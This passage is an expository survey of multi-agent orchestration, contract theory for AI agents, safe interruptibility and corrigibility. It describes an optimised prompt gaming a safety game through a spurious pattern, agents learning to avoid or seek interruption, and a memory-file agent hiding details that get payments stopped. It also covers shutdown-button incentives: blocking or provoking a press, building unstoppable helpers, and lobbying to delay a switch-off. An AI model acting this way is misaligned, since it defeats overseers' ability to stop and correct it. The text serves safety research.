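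The method also needs information that a commander may not have. To relabel a record, the manager must know every action the worker took and how likely the current worker would be to take it. HIRO therefore departs from Dayan and Hinton's rule of information hiding. A firm that rents its model may have a log of the actions but no access to the probabilities. Better records also only help the manager predict the worker. If the worker has learned something harmful, correcting that requires changing its incentives, which relabelling does not do.

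Nachum and colleagues also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, which avoids the problem. This beat HIRO on a simple task, collecting apples while avoiding bombs, which suggests that HIRO's correction is imperfect. Freezing did worse on the harder navigation tasks because the robot needed new skills as it reached new parts of the maze.

### Training an orchestrator over frozen agents

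Developers of language-model teams now usually freeze the subordinates and train only the orchestrator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 works, describes this as the most common approach in practice and the one that needs the fewest resources. Training the orchestrator and subordinates together is also possible, but it tends to be unstable without special corrections.

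*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Puppeteer, an early example of a learned orchestrator. At each step, the orchestrator picks which agent should work next. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, rewarding it for correct or high-quality answers and penalizing it for the compute it uses. AOrchestra and DynaFlow instead train their orchestrators to imitate recorded runs of a stronger model. DynaFlow's orchestrator writes a short program that specifies which subordinate does what and who receives whose results.

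| System | What the orchestrator learned from | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppeteer (Dang and colleagues) | Rewards for its own attempts | Average score on four benchmarks, with larger models as agents | 0.689 | 0.773 |
| AOrchestra (Ruan and colleagues) | 2,000 recorded runs | 165 GAIA tasks | 57% | 68% |
| DynaFlow (Li and colleagues) | 2,257 examples, then the best 712 | 688 questions in mathematics, science and research | 76% | 88% |

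The subordinates' models didn't change, so the gains came from the orchestrators, though not only from better orders. AOrchestra's trained orchestrator also made 56% more attempts, and the average cost of a task rose from $0.36 to $0.68. In almost all settings, by contrast, Puppeteer used less computing as it learned. Its gain also depended heavily on the agents. The average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632 with a mixture of small models, but from 0.507 to 0.615 when every agent ran on the same small model.

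With frozen subordinates, μ stays constant and so does the manager's transition function, so old records remain valid. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, use this to evaluate a new orchestrator from the old one's runs. If the old orchestrator orders "thorough" in 20% of cases and the new one would do so in 60%, a recorded run with one such order counts three times as much. The subordinates' behaviour cancels out because it is equally likely under both orchestrators. If the subordinates had also changed, the calculation would need another ratio for each of their actions.

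Liu and Xiong accept a new orchestrator only if a cautious estimate of its advantage, based on fresh runs, is above zero. They prove that every version accepted this way is very probably an improvement. Learned systems rarely come with such an assurance, but this one holds only for the subordinates that took part in those runs.

Even when the agents under it are frozen, the orchestrator's own choices still depend on one another. For example, asking a second agent to read an invoice and sending that reading to the matching agent help only if the orchestrator does both. Liu and Xiong prove that a training method that credits each choice separately can miss half of the possible gain.

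Freezing the subordinates prevents their skills from improving. On DynaFlow's graduate-level science questions, the trained orchestrator and its team answered about 85% correctly, while a single copy of the same model that revised its own answers reached 88%. Li and colleagues attribute some of the failures to subordinates' wrong intermediate conclusions, which misled later checks, and others to the orchestrator passing over the correct evidence. Better orders might fix the second problem, but the first probably requires better subordinates, and the researchers leave training them to future work.

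Even a frozen subordinate lacks a specification. Ruan and colleagues tested one orchestrator with two types of subordinate, built on different software, on 70 command-line tasks. The two teams solved 34 and 31 tasks, which the researchers take as evidence that subordinates are interchangeable. But their percentages imply that the first team solved 28 of the 44 medium tasks and 5 of the 24 hard ones, while the second solved 21 and 8. These numbers are small enough for chance to matter, but two types of subordinate given the same orders can reach similar totals while succeeding on different tasks. A firm that swapped one type for the other could find errors in a different kind of invoice than before.

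The people training an orchestrator also may not control whether the models under it stay frozen. Puppeteer's larger agents included models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could use only through an interface. Those companies could replace the models even if the researchers changed nothing.

Subordinates that learn in stages are a reasonable compromise. Zhang mentions a system called DEPART that alternates between training its planner and the agents that carry out the plans, keeping one fixed while the other learns. The invoice firm could do something similar by keeping every agent's version fixed between announced update dates and marking each record with the version that produced it.

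After a change, it could try each order on the old invoices it uses for audits. Twenty trials of "thorough" would yield about 18 successes and twenty of "fast" about 10, which is nearly always enough to choose the right order. In the earlier example, the 1,600 old records favored the wrong order.

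## Steering a learned subordinate by reward

Even an orchestrator that has found the right instruction can't be sure its subordinate will carry it out well. A reading agent told to be thorough may check an invoice twice or skim it once, and the firm sees only whether the payment was correct. One remedy is to reward the agent when the work succeeds. Economists developed the theory of such rewards for employees and contractors, who also do much of their work unobserved.

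In a principal-agent problem, the principal wants a task done, and the agent has to make the effort to do it. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes the version with hidden action, in which the principal sees only the outcome. The outcome depends partly on chance, so a success doesn't prove that the agent took care. The principal first offers a contract that lists a payment for each possible outcome, and the agent then takes whichever action is best for him under it.

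### What counts as payment

A trained agent can be rewarded with points in training, a larger computing budget or further work. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) also treats an agent's tenure, reputation and retained memory as terms of its contract. The paper adds that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. For example, promising more work won't change the behavior of a frozen agent that starts every invoice with no memory or mention of past results.

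Training by reward differs from paying a worker in other ways too. An employer gives up €100 to pay a €100 bonus, but a trainer gives up nothing more by awarding 100 points instead of one. A trainer can also subtract points freely, whereas a worker without savings can't pay a fine.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that an AI agent's goal conflicts with its designer's whenever the stated reward differs from what people value. This can happen even though the designer chooses the agent's goal, whereas employees bring their own wants to the job. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

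### A bonus and an audit

The theory applies most directly when the agent belongs to another company that charges for its work. Suppose the invoice firm hires such an agent to read invoices. Careful work costs the agent 2 per invoice and succeeds 90% of the time, while hasty work costs nothing and succeeds 60% of the time. With a bonus *b* for each success, the agent earns 0.9*b* − 2 on average by being careful and 0.6*b* by being hasty. Care is worthwhile for the agent if

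0.9*b* − 2 ≥ 0.6*b*, or *b* ≥ 2 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 6.67.

If a success is worth *v* to the firm, paying this bonus beats accepting hasty work for nothing when

0.9 × (*v* − 6.67) > 0.6*v*, or *v* > 20.

Careful work raises the success rate by 30 percentage points and costs the agent 2, so it creates more value than it costs when a success is worth more than 6.67. But if a success is worth between 6.67 and 20, the firm does better to accept hasty work. To get careful work, it would have to pay the agent 6 on average, because a hasty agent would earn 4 on average from lucky successes, and a careful one must earn at least that much after subtracting the cost of 2.

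Suppose an audit catches hasty work half the time and cancels the bonus. Haste then earns only 0.3*b*, so a bonus of 2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 3.33 is enough. Before the cost of the audit, the firm gains from paying this bonus if a success is worth more than 10. If an inspection always reveals haste, the firm can carry out such an audit by inspecting half of the successes at random. The table assumes that each inspection costs 4.

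| Successes inspected | Smallest bonus | Average bonus paid per invoice | Average inspection cost per invoice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.67 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Half | 3.33 | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| All | 2.22 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

Monitoring and incentives can therefore partly replace each other, and here combining them is cheapest. If the firm inspects half the successes, it gains from securing care when a success is worth more than 16, after accounting for the cost of inspections. If each inspection cost more than 6.67, the firm would do better to drop this audit and pay the full bonus. It couldn't rely on the audit alone, because an audit deters nobody without a bonus to cancel.

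The firm saves money by inspecting only successful invoices, because failed ones earn no bonus. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) analyses contracts of this kind, in which the principal sees a first signal before deciding whether to pay for an inspection.

*Monitoring versus incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2001) shows that a principal should monitor less and use stronger incentives when the agent can bear larger losses. If the firm could fine the agent 4 for each failure, a bonus of 2.67 would get the agent to take care without any audit, and the firm would pay 2 on average, which is exactly what care costs.

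All these figures assume that the auditor is honest and never mistakes careful work for hasty work, and that the firm keeps inspecting. Once the agent is careful, inspections stop finding problems, but if a manager cancels them to save money, the agent will return to hasty work.

In training, the agent's side of the calculation still holds, but the firm's side doesn't. Trainers often subtract points for computing, as in Puppeteer. If careful work loses 2 points for computing and a success earns 5, careful work scores 2.5 on average and hasty work scores 3, so training favours hasty work. The trainer can raise the reward to 10 at no expense, however little a success is worth.

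### Paying an agent that chooses its own model

An outside agent can also save money by secretly using a cheaper model. Paying it by the token, the small unit of text companies use to bill for models, doesn't prevent this and encourages long-winded work. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a contract that gives the agent a share of the value of its result. The agent privately chooses a model and a number of tokens. Accuracy rises with more tokens but levels off at a limit that depends on the model.

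Let τ be the smallest share at which the agent would spend any tokens on a given model. If that is the only model available, the customer's best offer is a share of √τ. For example, if τ is 4%, she should offer 20%, and the agent will reach 80% of the model's ceiling.

The problem is harder when the agent can choose between two models and the customer can't see which one it uses. Suppose the cheap model has a ceiling of 60% and a τ of 4%, while the better one has a ceiling of 90% and a τ of 9%. If the customer could see the choice, she would offer the agent a 30% share for using the better model. But at a 30% share the agent earns more with the cheap model, and it switches to the better one only at about 42%. If perfect accuracy is worth 100, the customer keeps about 41 at a 42% share, compared with 38 from the cheap model at its best share and 44 if she could see the choice. Paying for the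 better model is still worthwhile here, but she keeps about 3 less because the choice is hidden.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their formulas to six pairs of open-weight models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning algorithms for both parties settled on contracts and responses close to the predicted ones. These algorithms learned by trial and error, so the result doesn't show how a language model would respond to such an offer. The contract also requires the customer to measure accuracy, but the invoice firm may not discover a wrong bank account for weeks.

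### Contracts over many steps

Most tasks take several steps, and an agent's choice at one step affects what it can earn later. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) model each step as a hidden-action problem. The principal observes the current situation and offers a contract. The agent sees both and takes an action the principal can't observe. The outcome determines the next situation and the agent's payment, which can't be negative. Each party tries to maximise its own total payoff over the whole task.

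Ivanov and colleagues look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a pair of policies under which, from every situation that could arise, each party is doing the best it can given the other's policy. Their algorithm alternates between the two parties:

1. Start with any contracts, such as no payments at all.
2. Hold the contracts fixed and find the agent's best policy.
3. Hold the agent's policy fixed and find the principal's best contracts.
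4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the contracts stop changing.

Holding one party fixed gives the other a stable environment, which HIRO's manager lacked. Ivanov and colleagues prove that, for a task of *T* steps, the algorithm reaches equilibrium in at most *T* + 1 rounds. It settles the last step first, because nothing follows it, and then works backwards. They also prove that every round brings the principal's estimate of each contract's worth closer to its final value, so stopping early still gives a partial solution.

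These proofs assume that each party finds its exact best policy. Another proof shows that when learning is imprecise, the principal's loss is bounded if she adds small payments to keep the agent from deviating. In tests on small random games, the learned contracts came within 1–2% of the best possible result even without these payments.

A harder test used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour, so their combined earnings are highest when each collects only its own colour. The principal learned contracts that produced the best joint result and paid out just over 30% of the agents' combined earnings. New agents trained from scratch under those contracts followed the principal's recommendations in about 80% to 90% of situations. Paying out the same total as a fixed share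 of the joint earnings worked much less well.

Only experiments support this last result, and the game was easier for the principal than real oversight would be. With several agents, the principal based payments on their actions, so none of those actions were hidden from it. The method also uses the agent's own estimates of its future rewards while the principal is learning, and the invoice firm wouldn't have these for another company's agent.

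Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, study a principal who must learn about the agent from experience. They prove that her total loss, compared with using the best contracts from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. With 100 times as many tasks, the total loss is about ten times as large, so the average loss per task is about 90% lower. But their principal knows the agent's costs and sees each action after she has paid for it.

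A principal who can commit in advance can do better than in Ivanov and colleagues' equilibrium. In the earlier example of a bonus without an audit, suppose that a success is worth 30 and the firm has two invoices. Paying 6.67 for each success leaves the firm with 21 per invoice on average, or 42 in total. Suppose the firm instead commits to paying no bonus on the second invoice if the first fails. The chance of the second bonus is worth 4 to the agent after its costs, so a first bonus of 2.67 is enough, and the firm's total rises to about 45.

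After a failure, however, carrying out its threat would cost the firm 3, because the agent would work hastily on the second invoice. If the agent expects the firm to relent, it will work hastily on the first invoice too. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) allows them and gives an efficient method for finding nearly optimal contracts that depend on past results. The method reduces the history to one number, the future gain the agent has been led to expect. The firm could commit itself by writing the rule into the orchestrator's code, but then it would also punish the agent for failures that weren't the agent's fault.

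### How language models respond to incentives

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether language models behave like the agents in this theory. A model could answer an easy question for a private reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee to find out which option in another agent's case was unsafe. Warning the other agent let the team succeed, and the model then received a share of the team's reward of 1. Helping therefore earned the model more if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee, which meant more than 45% when the fee was 0.10.

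In one experiment the partner followed a script, and each model made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. It never helped when helping would lower its payoff by 0.05 and always helped when helping would raise it by 0.05. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping lowered its payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. In its recorded reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

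Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of the decisions where helping meant a loss, but in only 15% of those where helping fell just short of breaking even. It must therefore have helped more often when the loss was larger, the opposite of what an incentive model would predict.

Fable 5 behaved differently in the full game, where its partner was also a model. It checked the other agent's case 56% of the time with no fee but only 6% at a fee of 0.15, although both would have gained from helping each other at any fee below 0.30. The payoffs in both experiments were also only numbers in a prompt. These results are therefore a poor guide to what a particular agent would do for a larger budget. The invoice firm would have to vary the reward on its own tasks and measure the agent's response, which *Incentive-Responsive Agents* calls elasticity.

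### Work that nobody measures

A reward for one part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers who are paid according to test scores and may neglect encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The paper shows that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. A fixed wage can be best even when part of the output is easy to measure.

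Malenfant's game shows that a measured result can hide how it was achieved. An automatic method rewrote the instructions of Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, to raise its score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the model checked for the hazard fell from 51% to 0.3%. The optimised instructions relied on the fact that the option with the highest displayed value in the game was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. Anyone who saw only the rise to 100% would have concluded that the agents had become excellent at warning each other.

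One reply is to reward the work more precisely. Malenfant's method compares pairs of cases that look identical but contain different hazards, so a model that guesses from appearances can't be right about both. Models optimised this way kept checking when the pattern changed, though the smaller open-weight models often failed to use what they had learned.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. The principal can restrict what the agent may do, as when the bank refuses any account that no clerk has confirmed. She can also divide the job between agents. The invoice firm could strongly reward one agent for reading totals, which the firm can check immediately against purchase orders, and assign new bank details to another agent that is not rewarded for speed. Leaving a task out of the reward works only if the agent already does it acceptably well. A pretrained language model might,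 but a system that learns only from reward would never learn the task.

### Results that several agents produce together

A principal can often measure only what a team produces together. Suppose four agents handle each invoice, and taking care lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 but adds 5 to the value of the result. If they divide that value equally, each gains only 1.25 from its own care, so all four will rush. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, attributes this free riding to the need to divide the whole output among the agents. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof that no such division can secure efficient effort. Each agent would have to lose the full 5 when it neglects its work, but the four shares together can fall only by 5, not by 20.

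Holmstrom's remedy is to add a principal who needn't pay out everything the team produces. If the result is worth 20 when all four agents take care, she can pay each of them 3 when it reaches 20 and nothing otherwise. Each agent gains 1 by being careful if the others are careful too. An agent that expects another to be hasty has no reason to take care. Rasmusen (1987) adds in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that contracts of this kind don't generally achieve the best result when agents dislike risk.

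The budget problem disappears in training because a trainer can give all four agents the full value of the result as a reward. It is still difficult to work out whose behaviour caused the result.

### Contracts that cannot foresee every case

No contract covers everything that might happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons: people can't think of every case, writing the terms costs too much, and some facts are impossible to verify. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same argument to language models, since nobody can specify the right reward for every possible input-output pair.

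Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the problem with a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because the reward includes no penalty for breaking vases. A human worker hired to do the same job would walk around it. Courts, customs and the fear of a bad reputation supply terms that the worker's contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI agents will also need a way to consult these outside norms, which differ too much from place to place for anyone to write them all into a reward.

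Language models make this reply more plausible than it was in 2018, because their training text contains much about what people expect of one another. When Fable 5 warned its partner to its own disadvantage, it behaved rather like the worker who avoids the vase. But a model may fill the gaps in its contract wrongly. If the packaging supplier becomes insolvent and someone asks the firm to pay a different account, the request could come from a legitimate administrator or from a fraudster. The firm should require its agents to pass such cases to a clerk rather than try to set a reward that handles them correctly.

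### Agents that do not pursue their reward

A more basic objection is that a trained agent may not value the reward that shaped it. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, but this doesn't require the agent to want the reward or even know about it. An agent that earned points for correct readings might have learned to aim for accuracy or tidy-looking records, or it might have no aim that a person could easily name. A bonus calculated on the assumption that the agent maximises its reward could then have no effect.

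Malenfant's results only partly support the objection. They show that a model can understand a payoff and still not maximise it, but the payoff came from a prompt, not from training. Trainers can still use the calculation to identify which behaviour earns more points, and training tends to strengthen that behaviour whatever the agent's goals are. In situations unlike those in training, however, the same behaviour may no longer do what the trainer intended.

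The objection matters most when an overseer decides how much monitoring to give up. If the reading agent ignores bonuses, the bonus achieves nothing. The audit no longer deters haste either, but it still finds half of the hasty work among the successes, and clerks can reread those invoices. The firm should therefore reduce its inspections only after it has raised the bonus and seen the agent take more care.

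## Stopping an agent that learns from being stopped

An agent that learns from reward can learn from being stopped, because it usually loses the reward it was about to earn. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a trip on route A and 6 for a trip on route B. Its operator interrupts half of its trips on route A, and it earns nothing for those. If the robot averages the points from all its trips on each route, it values route A at 5 and switches to route B, where nobody stops it. If it leaves the interrupted trips out of the average, it still values route A at 10 and keeps using it.

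Because it averages everything, the robot has learned to avoid its operator, who may have stopped it only to let a lorry pass. It could also learn to seek interruptions if they raised its score, for example if the operator carried it to its destination and it still collected the points. An agent is interruptible if it does not learn from interruptions to avoid or seek them. Interruptibility depends on what the agent learns from a stop, regardless of which switch or credential the overseer uses.

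### Learning rules for a single agent

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour and not as an event in the world around it. Normally the agent follows its policy π. During an interruption it follows another policy, σ, such as "stand still". Let *I*(*s*) be 1 if someone orders a stop in situation *s* and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the chance that the agent obeys. The agent then takes action *a* with probability

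θ*I*(*s*) × σ(*a* | *s*) + (1 − θ*I*(*s*)) × π(*a* | *s*).

The agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its policy π becomes in the long run as good as the best policy for a world in which nobody will interrupt the agent again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), each giving the total reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the agent moves the estimate towards a target made up of the reward *r* it has just received and the value of the next situation *s*′, multiplied by a discount γ for delay:

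- Q-learning: *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) of any action *a*′
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action *a*′ that the agent actually took next

Suppose that after entering route A, the robot can continue, which earns 10, or stand still, which earns nothing. An interruption, which happens half the time, makes it stand still. Without discounting, Q-learning values entering the route at 10, because continuing is the best next action and still earns 10 whenever the robot does it. Sarsa values entering at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot switches to route B.

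Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also show that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it. A weaker version of the result holds even for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great intelligence doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, can also be made safely interruptible.

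Neither Q-learning nor the repaired Sarsa discards any records. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted records can itself introduce a bias. Suppose a clear trip on route A earns 10 points, but half the trips meet ice that nobody can see from the start, and driving over it loses 14 points. An icy trip then scores −4, and without interruptions the route averages 3. If the operator stops the robot whenever it meets ice, and the robot discards those trips, its records contain only the clear ones. It then values route A at 10 and prefers it to route B, which is worth 6.

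Q-learning avoids this mistake only if the robot sometimes drives on over the ice and finds out what that costs. The proofs accordingly require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which means that it must sometimes ignore a stop order. One schedule that satisfies them sets the chance of obeying at step *t* to

θ = 1 − *c* ÷ ln *t*,

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* at 1, the agent still ignores about one order in fourteen after a million steps. With *c* at 0.1, it ignores about one in 140. No finance controller would accept such a stop button on agents that pay real suppliers. The agents could learn in a simulation, where an ignored order does no harm, but they would learn only about the situations somebody had put into it.

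Interruptibility can also reduce an agent's reward after learning. The robot that values route A at 10 keeps using it and averages 5 a trip because the operator still stops it half the time, although it could have earned 6 on route B. More seriously, an interruptible agent doesn't learn from a stop that its behavior was wrong. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct and that only the interruptions might distort what the agent learns. If the controller stops an interruptible agent because it is paying a fraudster, the agent will try to pay him again after the restart unless somebody has also corrected its reward or its limits.

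### Learning from other agents' interruptions

An agent can learn to prevent people from interrupting another agent. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to stay close. When snow falls, Adam doesn't dare to brake, even though his brakes still work. Nobody ever interrupted Bob's car, so giving each car a learning rule that is safe for a single agent would not have prevented this.

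The invoice firm could have the same problem if its agents were still learning. Suppose a reading agent earns a point whenever the firm pays the right account, which happens 90% of the time after a thorough reading and 50% after a fast one. Thorough readings mention doubtful details, so the controller stops half of the payments that follow them, right and wrong alike. Thorough reading then earns a point only 45% of the time, so the agent learns to read fast. Although the controller stopped only the paying agents, she taught the reading agent not to give her reasons to intervene.

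Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over to such groups, because it compares an agent with the best possible policy. What is best for one agent depends on what the others do, and groups of learning agents often never settle on stable behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which concerns each step of learning and not the final result. It has two conditions, which must hold whatever situations trigger the interruptions and whatever the agents do while interrupted:

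1. The chance of obeying, θ, can rise towards 1 while the agents still try every combination of actions in every situation infinitely often.
2. What an agent learns from a step does not depend on θ. For every possible new estimate *q*,

*P*(new estimate = *q* | all agents' current estimates, *s*, *a*, θ) = *P*(new estimate = *q* | all agents' current estimates, *s*, *a*).

The definition still allows interruptions to make some situations come up more often than others. If a group of agents could settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, this may tip it towards one of them.

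**Agents that see one another's actions.** A joint action learner keeps a separate estimate for every combination of actions the group might take. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such agents satisfy the definition if they explore enough and their learning rule is "neutral". A rule is neutral if its formula doesn't use θ and each record the agents learn from is independent of θ, given the situation, everyone's actions and the current estimates. Q-learning is neutral, but Sarsa isn't, because its records include the next action, which an operator may have forced.

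The proof relies on the fact that an interruption changes which actions the agents take, but the same combination of actions in the same situation has the same results whether or not somebody forced it. A reading agent of this kind would keep separate estimates for "thorough reading, payment sent" and "thorough reading, payment stopped", so the stops would not lower the first estimate.

This approach requires many estimates because each agent needs one for every combination of the agents' actions. If each of the firm's twenty-one agents had only two possible actions, every agent would need about two million estimates for each situation.

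**Agents that see only their own actions.** Independent learners need just two estimates each, but a neutral rule no longer protects them. The counterexample is a game in which two agents, X and Y, each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match. Suppose Y currently favours 1 and chooses at random in 20% of rounds, so it chooses 0 in 10% of them. When X chooses 0, it earns a point 10% of the time. Now an operator forces Y to choose 1 in half of all rounds. X's choice of 0 earns a point only 5% of the time, and X can't tell why. If Y explores at rate ε, the chance is

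(ε ÷ 2) × (1 − θ),

which depends on θ and so breaks the second condition.

El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the result by giving every agent a signal at the end of each step that indicates whether anyone in the group was interrupted. The agents then drop every interrupted step from their records. In the remaining records, an agent's action leads to each result exactly as often as it would if nobody could interrupt the group, so independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration also satisfy the definition. The signal is easy to supply because it can arrive with the reward.

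Pruning discards much of the data when the group is large. If an operator interrupts each of twenty-one agents independently in 5% of steps, only 0.95²¹ ≈ 34% of the records remain. The proof also requires that interruptions depend on the situation and the agents' actions but not on the outcomes of those actions, so it does not cover the robot on the ice.

This condition is hard to meet in real oversight. When the controller stopped right and wrong payments alike, pruning would have restored the correct figures of 90% for thorough reading and 50% for fast. But if she did her job well and stopped every wrong payment and no right ones, every payment left in the records would be right, so thorough and fast reading would both score 100% and the agent would have no reason to take care. An overseer who steps in because something has gone wrong should therefore record the bad result and let the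 agent learn from it.

### What carries over to language models

These proofs concern agents that store their estimates in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, but suggest that a network might learn more often from steps long after the last interruption. The accompanying table compares the proofs' main assumptions with how agents built on language models work.

| Assumption | Does it hold for language-model agents? |
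|---|---|
| A separate estimate for each situation and action | No. All situations share the same weights, so what a model learns from one stop can affect its behaviour elsewhere |
| A neutral learning rule, such as Q-learning | Often not. Developers commonly adjust the policy directly, the case Orseau and Armstrong leave open |
| Agents see the whole situation | No. An agent receives only the text that its harness passes on |
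| Agents try everything infinitely often | No. There are far too many possible texts |
| Every situation can be reached from every other | No. The firm may never recover money paid to a fraudster |
| Agents learn when someone has interrupted the group | Yes, if the harness tells them |

The invoice firm's agents are interruptible for a simpler reason. Their weights don't change in use, so they don't learn from being stopped. The firm can lose this advantage in two ways. An agent with a memory file might write, "Payments that mention new bank details get stopped," and leave such details out the next day, though staff can delete that line. The developer might also train its next model on records of past runs, including the stopped ones, and it can correct for the stops only if somebody has marked which runs were stopped.

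A language model can also respond to a stop it has never experienced, because its training text contains many descriptions of machines and off switches. A rule about learning from past interruptions doesn't cover an agent that works out in advance what a shutdown would do to its task. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky therefore treats interruptibility as one part of the larger problem of corrigibility.

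### Corrigibility and the agents an agent builds

An agent is corrigible if it cooperates with being corrected or shut down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements. The agent must tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so it may create another agent only if that agent is corrigible too.

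A small version of the problem involves an agent that has a shutdown button and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Suppose finishing its task scores 100, shutting down scores 80, and the chance that someone presses the button is 50%. The agent expects 90. Blocking the button would raise this to 100, so the agent will give up as much as 10 points to block it. If shutting down scores 120, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving. Only a shutdown score of exactly 100 removes both incentives, and the required score changes whenever the agent's expected score from continuing changes.

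Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deception or for blocking its shutdown button doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still scores higher if it finds a way to influence its programmers that the penalty doesn't cover.

A method called utility indifference recalculates the shutdown score automatically. Let *U*ₙ be the score for the normal task and *U*ₛ the score for shutting down properly. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action *a*, its score is *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*), where

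*f*(*a*) = expected *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button − expected *U*ₛ if somebody does.

The agent then expects the same score with or without a press, so it will not give up points to change the chance of one. But the same adjustment also removes any reason for the agent to keep its subordinates under control. Suppose the orchestrator at the invoice firm worked this way and could build a helper with or without a stop function. Leaving the function out would save a little effort, worth one point.

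| | Helper that stops on command | Helper that cannot be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Task score if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment *f* | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total score after a press | 99 | 100 |

The orchestrator builds the helper that cannot be stopped. It would do so even if the failed shutdown scored minus a million, because the adjustment compensates it in full. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the gain and however large the damage. In their example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines respond to a shutdown command.

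The adjustment also rewards an agent for arranging a shutdown whenever things go badly. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its expected score is 5 if it just watches the toss. If it builds a device that presses the shutdown button on tails, its expected score rises to 10, because heads is then the only result that can occur without a press.

Requiring the agent to put keeping every subordinate stoppable above everything else would be too strict, since it might spend all its resources checking repeatedly that it can stop them. Someone has to decide how much effort the agent should put into meeting the requirement. They also have to define stopping, because a crane that halts at once may leave a load hanging over people's heads.

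*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) claims to solve the problem for agents that maximise an explicit score. Holtman adds a safety layer to the agent's scoring and reports a proof that an agent with this layer meets all the requirements Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button, including the one about subordinates. The layer also gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts, which utility indifference failed to do.

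Holtman's running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. Each petrol car earns it 2 points until the public presses a button to end petrol car production, and loses it 2 points after that. Each electric car earns it 1 point both before and after the press. In each period the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining capacity to lobby. Without the safety layer, it lobbies to delay the press, and in simulations where it has enough influence, nobody presses the button during the factory's 25 periods. The lobbying stops if the reward for an electric car rises to exactly 2 points after the press, but if it rises further, the agent lobbies for an earlier press. The safety layer builds on the idea that the agent can calculate the balancing amount itself when somebody presses the button.

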